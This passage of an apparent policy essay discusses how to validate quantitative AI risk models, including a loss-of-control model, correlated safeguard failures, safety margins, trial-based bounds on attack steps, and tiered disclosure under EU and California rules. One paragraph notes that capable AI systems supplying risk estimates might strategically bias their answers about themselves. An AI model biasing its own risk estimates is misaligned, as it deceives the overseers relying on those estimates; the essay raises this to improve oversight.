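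| Declaring a system safe | Measured limit on a necessary step | Enough failed attempts in realistic trials to support the bound | Inference |

The requirement for exploration is light because building a model can be worthwhile even if nobody uses its output. It forces analysts to write down what they think has to happen before harm occurs, and shows them which steps lack evidence. The loss-of-control preprint would pass the provenance test because its notes state which values the authors inferred, so readers can challenge those values one at a time.

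Ranking safeguards requires testing different assumptions about how their failures are related, because those assumptions can reverse the order. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 40% of the time. One plan adds a second safeguard that fails 30% of the time, and the other replaces the existing one with a safeguard that fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards in the first plan fail together only 12% of the time, so the first plan is better. If they fail together as often as possible, they do so 30% of the time, and the second plan is better. A manager who sees both results knows that the choice depends on whether the two safeguards share a weakness, which engineers can investigate.

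When an estimate is compared with a threshold, its actual size matters, so analysts should record which experts and model components produced it. Simulated experts should take the calibration test too. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the AI systems supplying the estimates have much in common with those being assessed, and that more capable systems might strategically bias their answers. Analysts should at least avoid asking an AI system to estimate its own risk.

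A record of component forecasts could also supply the safety margin that the EU code requires. Suppose a model multiplies three probabilities, and that earlier forecasts of such probabilities were right on average, with lognormal errors, and nine out of ten true values were no more than twice the forecast. If the three errors are independent, the corresponding margin for the product is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 2³, or 8. A company with a limit of 1% would need an estimate below about 0.3% in the first case and 0.125% in the second. The margin covers errors in the three probabilities but not paths to harm that the model omits.

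Declaring a system safe is the hardest use of a risk model to justify. In the loss-of-control model, the most likely input values are consistent with any risk up to about 38% if nothing is assumed about dependence between steps, so the model could not support a claim that the risk is below 1%. Adding safeguards with guessed probabilities would not lower the upper bound on risk much, because the bound for each path depends on its least likely step.

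Measuring one step of an attack well can support a stronger claim than estimating the probabilities of a dozen steps. If every attack of a certain kind requires a particular step, the whole attack can't succeed more often than that step does. Suppose an AI system fails at the step in all of 1,000 independent, realistic trials. By the rule of three, its success rate at that step is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the whole attack, whatever the other probabilities are and however they are related.

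The limit applies to each attempt, however, so a hundred attempts could still have up to a 30% chance of at least one success. The trials must also bring out the system's full ability, and attackers must have no way around the step. Jackson and colleagues suggest using risk models as evidence within a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Evidence about whether the step is necessary and how good the trials were would belong in the same argument.

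### Cost, secrecy and delay

These tests would need substantial resources, and the workshop's participants thought that risk modelling and AI evaluation were already short of them. Estimating dependence can be especially laborious, because a model with *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Jackson and colleagues note that ten inputs give 45 pairs. The loss-of-control model has 23 inputs and therefore 253 pairs, which is more correlations than any panel will estimate carefully.

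Building smaller risk models would make validation less expensive, as would running the stress test with a few shared causes and one extreme case instead of eliciting every correlation. Large trials will remain expensive, but they are needed only for thresholds and claims of safety, where the losses from a mistake could far exceed the price of the trial. The EU code already lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports, but a small company with a very dangerous AI model would still need the evidence.

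Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker. The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees general findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. They thought a model's structure was often more useful to share than its parameter values, which can be more sensitive. But anyone who sees only the structure can't tell whether a parameter's range came from a trial or a guess.

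Reviewers with full access could instead publish summary figures that would not help an attacker. They could report, for example, that 12 of 23 inputs had no direct source, that the experts got 24 of 30 test questions right, and by what factor the result changed when dependence was assumed. Existing rules would allow this. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security details but requires them to describe and justify the redactions where possible and to keep the full text for five years. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives reports with no redactions except those that national security laws require.

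Companies also fear liability if they disclose a danger before they can fix it. The workshop's participants suggested legal protection for good-faith disclosures. That could encourage candour, but it would need limits. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by disclosing a serious risk and then doing nothing about it.

Developers may object that an AI system will be out of date by the time reviewers finish. That is a good reason to test components that several systems share and to register forecasts early, while a system is still in training. The tests are still needed, because an estimate that goes out of date before anyone can check it is a weak basis for claiming that a system is safe.

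Safety advocates may worry that if regulators could act only on validated models, a company could dismiss every warning as unvalidated and carry on. Applying different standards to different decisions reduces this problem. A rough model that shows a plausible path to disaster can justify another trial or a limited release, both of which are fairly easy to reverse, without meeting the standard for a declaration of safety. But a long pause can do harm, for instance by keeping a useful medical system from patients, so a regulator that relies on a model to impose one should have to meet the requirements for setting thresholds, including independent review and an expiry date. In an emergency, the regulator could follow the bank guidance and use the model's estimate before validation is complete, while stating the estimate's limitations and regularly reviewing the restrictions.
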